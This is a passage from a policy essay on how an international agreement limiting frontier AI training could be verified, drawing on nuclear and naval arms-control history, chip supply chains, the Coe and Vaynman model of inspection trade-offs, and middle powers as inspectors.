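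Declarations were also the system's weakness. Before 1991 the agency mostly visited sites that governments had declared, and Iraq ran a secret programme at other sites, some of them next to buildings that inspectors were visiting. In 1997 the agency introduced an additional agreement that gives it more information and wider access, but states can choose whether to accept it. An AI inspectorate that checked only declared data centres could miss a hidden one in the same way.

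Nuclear inspections are also politically easier in one respect, because the states with the most nuclear weapons don't have to open their weapons plants to the IAEA. An agreement on frontier AI would have to start with the most advanced developers in the most powerful states.

### Why domestic chips matter more than the count

Today a few companies could supply nearly all the records that inspectors need. Nvidia sells most AI chips, TSMC makes them, and three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory. If South Korea, India and Canada all had frontier developers, the sellers would still know how many chips each had bought, so accounting for three more states' chips would take little extra work.

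A state that makes its own chips controls those records. It can understate production, or send some of the chips to a secret site without a foreign supplier noticing. It also controls the chips' built-in software. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests using such software to report where chips are and what they are doing, but other states would have little reason to trust reports from chips that the inspected state had designed.

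China, the main case, would need the equivalent of 400,000 H100s to reach the limit of 5 × 10^27 operations within a year. That is about 45% of what Huawei will make in 2026, and China could hardly hide that many chips. Under Epoch AI's optimistic projection for Huawei, the same number would be only 2 to 3% of a year's output by 2030. If the limit had been lowered by then to match better algorithms, about 0.05% of that output might be enough to reach it.

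Domestic chip production also weakens enforcement. If a state that imports its chips breaks an agreement, its suppliers can cut it off without harming the parties that complied. This solves Oye's punishment problem, but it doesn't work against a state with its own chip factories.

For verification, designing chips at home matters much less than manufacturing them there. Many countries could design an AI processor and have TSMC make it, which would leave the records in Taiwan. Even a domestic factory depends on foreign tools for a long time, and the sellers of those tools have records too. Advanced chip factories are few and enormous, so inspectors could watch what leaves them if the government let them in.

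American export controls therefore make verification easier now, by limiting how many chips China could hide, but harder later, by encouraging China to make its own chips, which outsiders can't count. Amodei wants to keep the controls while seeking cooperation with China on safety, which may be reasonable for the next few years. After that, an agreement would probably need inspectors inside Chinese chip factories.

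### When inspection reveals too much

Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare mainly because inspections reveal more than whether a state is complying. For example, inspectors looking for forbidden missiles may also learn how to attack the base they are inspecting.

In their model, an agreement that relies only on spying holds if cheating doesn't pay. Leaving out a discount for future gains, the condition is

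[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that cheating succeeds in a given period, τ is the chance that the other side notices a cheat who hasn't yet succeeded, S is the most the cheat can lose when the deal collapses, G is its gain from success and k is the cost of trying. Monitoring has to be more reliable when a state can cheat faster. Suppose S is 3, G is 10 and k is 0.5. If cheating has a 20% chance of success in each period, the other side needs at least a 38% chance of noticing it. If the chance of success rises to 30%, the other side needs at least a 76% chance.

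If spying isn't enough to detect cheating, a state must open itself to inspection. But more openness gives the inspecting side more military information, and at some point using that information becomes more attractive than keeping the deal. No agreement is possible when deterring cheating requires more openness than is safe.

Their cases fit this reasoning fairly well. Between the world wars the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count, but not aircraft or armies. Civilian aircraft factories could switch to making bombers, so limits on air forces would have required inspections. Britain refused inspections partly because they would have exposed how little it had in stock. In the 1990s Saddam Hussein obstructed inspections of his palaces because the United States was trying to overthrow him and could have used what inspectors learned about his security. American officials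 took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 limited what inspectors could learn. The United States had first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, but then realised it couldn't accept them itself, so the two sides settled for much narrower access. At a missile factory, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of a forbidden type without revealing the details of permitted ones. A similar sensor at the gate of a chip factory could count AI chips without revealing how the factory made them.

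Daley applies this argument to AI and finds that training clusters lie between missile silos and biology laboratories. Clusters are large and visible, like silos, but the same cluster may be used to train a commercial model and analyse intelligence on the same day. A rival could use even a simple record of when the chips were busy to work out how often a developer runs experiments.

He also expects the problem to reinforce itself. A government that fears spying will release less data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement can then use that doubt to demand closer inspection, which increases the fear of spying. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Neither government based its number on seismology. They also disagreed on other points, and the treaty signed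 that year did not cover underground tests.

More developers would probably make this trade-off worse, although Coe and Vaynman model only two states. Information leaked from an inspection could reach eight rivals instead of one. A common inspectorate could help if it reported only whether each state was complying, but every government would have to trust the inspectors. Chips that could prove cryptographically how much training they had done, and reveal nothing else, would be better still, but Daley considers this unproven against a determined state.

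### Middle powers as inspectors

A better case for more developers is that middle powers with their own AI could help run an agreement. They would understand the technology well enough to spot cheating, and China and the United States might each accept inspectors from these countries more readily than inspectors from the other.

Sweden is an encouraging example. It had learned a lot about nuclear weapons before it gave up the idea of building one, and in 1976 it proposed an international group of scientists to work out how to detect nuclear tests. Daley credits the group with two decades of trials that later shaped the monitoring system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Hans Blix, a Swede, led the IAEA from 1981 to 1997. Brazil and Argentina, which both had nuclear programmes and distrusted each other, set up a joint agency in 1991 through which each country's experts inspect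 the other's plants.

But Sweden was a trusted inspector partly because it had stopped its own nuclear weapons programme. A South Korean or French inspector whose country was trying to overtake the leading AI developers would have an obvious use for their secrets. A state also doesn't need its own frontier developer to have the expertise for inspections. Britain doesn't have one, yet its AI Security Institute tests the world's leading models, and Burnham has offered the institute's help to other countries. A good testing institute costs far less than a frontier developer and gives other states less reason for suspicion.

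A state with a serious AI developer of its own might also have more reason to join an agreement, because it could trade restraint for a share of the benefits or a say in the rules. Japan was allowed three-fifths as much naval tonnage as the United States or Britain in 1922 because it had a navy that they wanted to limit. A state that only rents foreign models has little to offer and may see a limit as a way for the leading developers to protect their business.

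That reward could also encourage states to build up before a deal. At Washington, Japan insisted on keeping its newest battleship, the *Mutsu*, and the United States and Britain each got two more modern ships in return. The Non-Proliferation Treaty avoided this bargaining by recognising as nuclear-weapon states only those that had tested a bomb before 1967, a date that had already passed when the treaty opened for signature. An AI agreement could use a similar cut-off, but states that missed it would need some other reason to sign, such as guaranteed access to the leaders' models.
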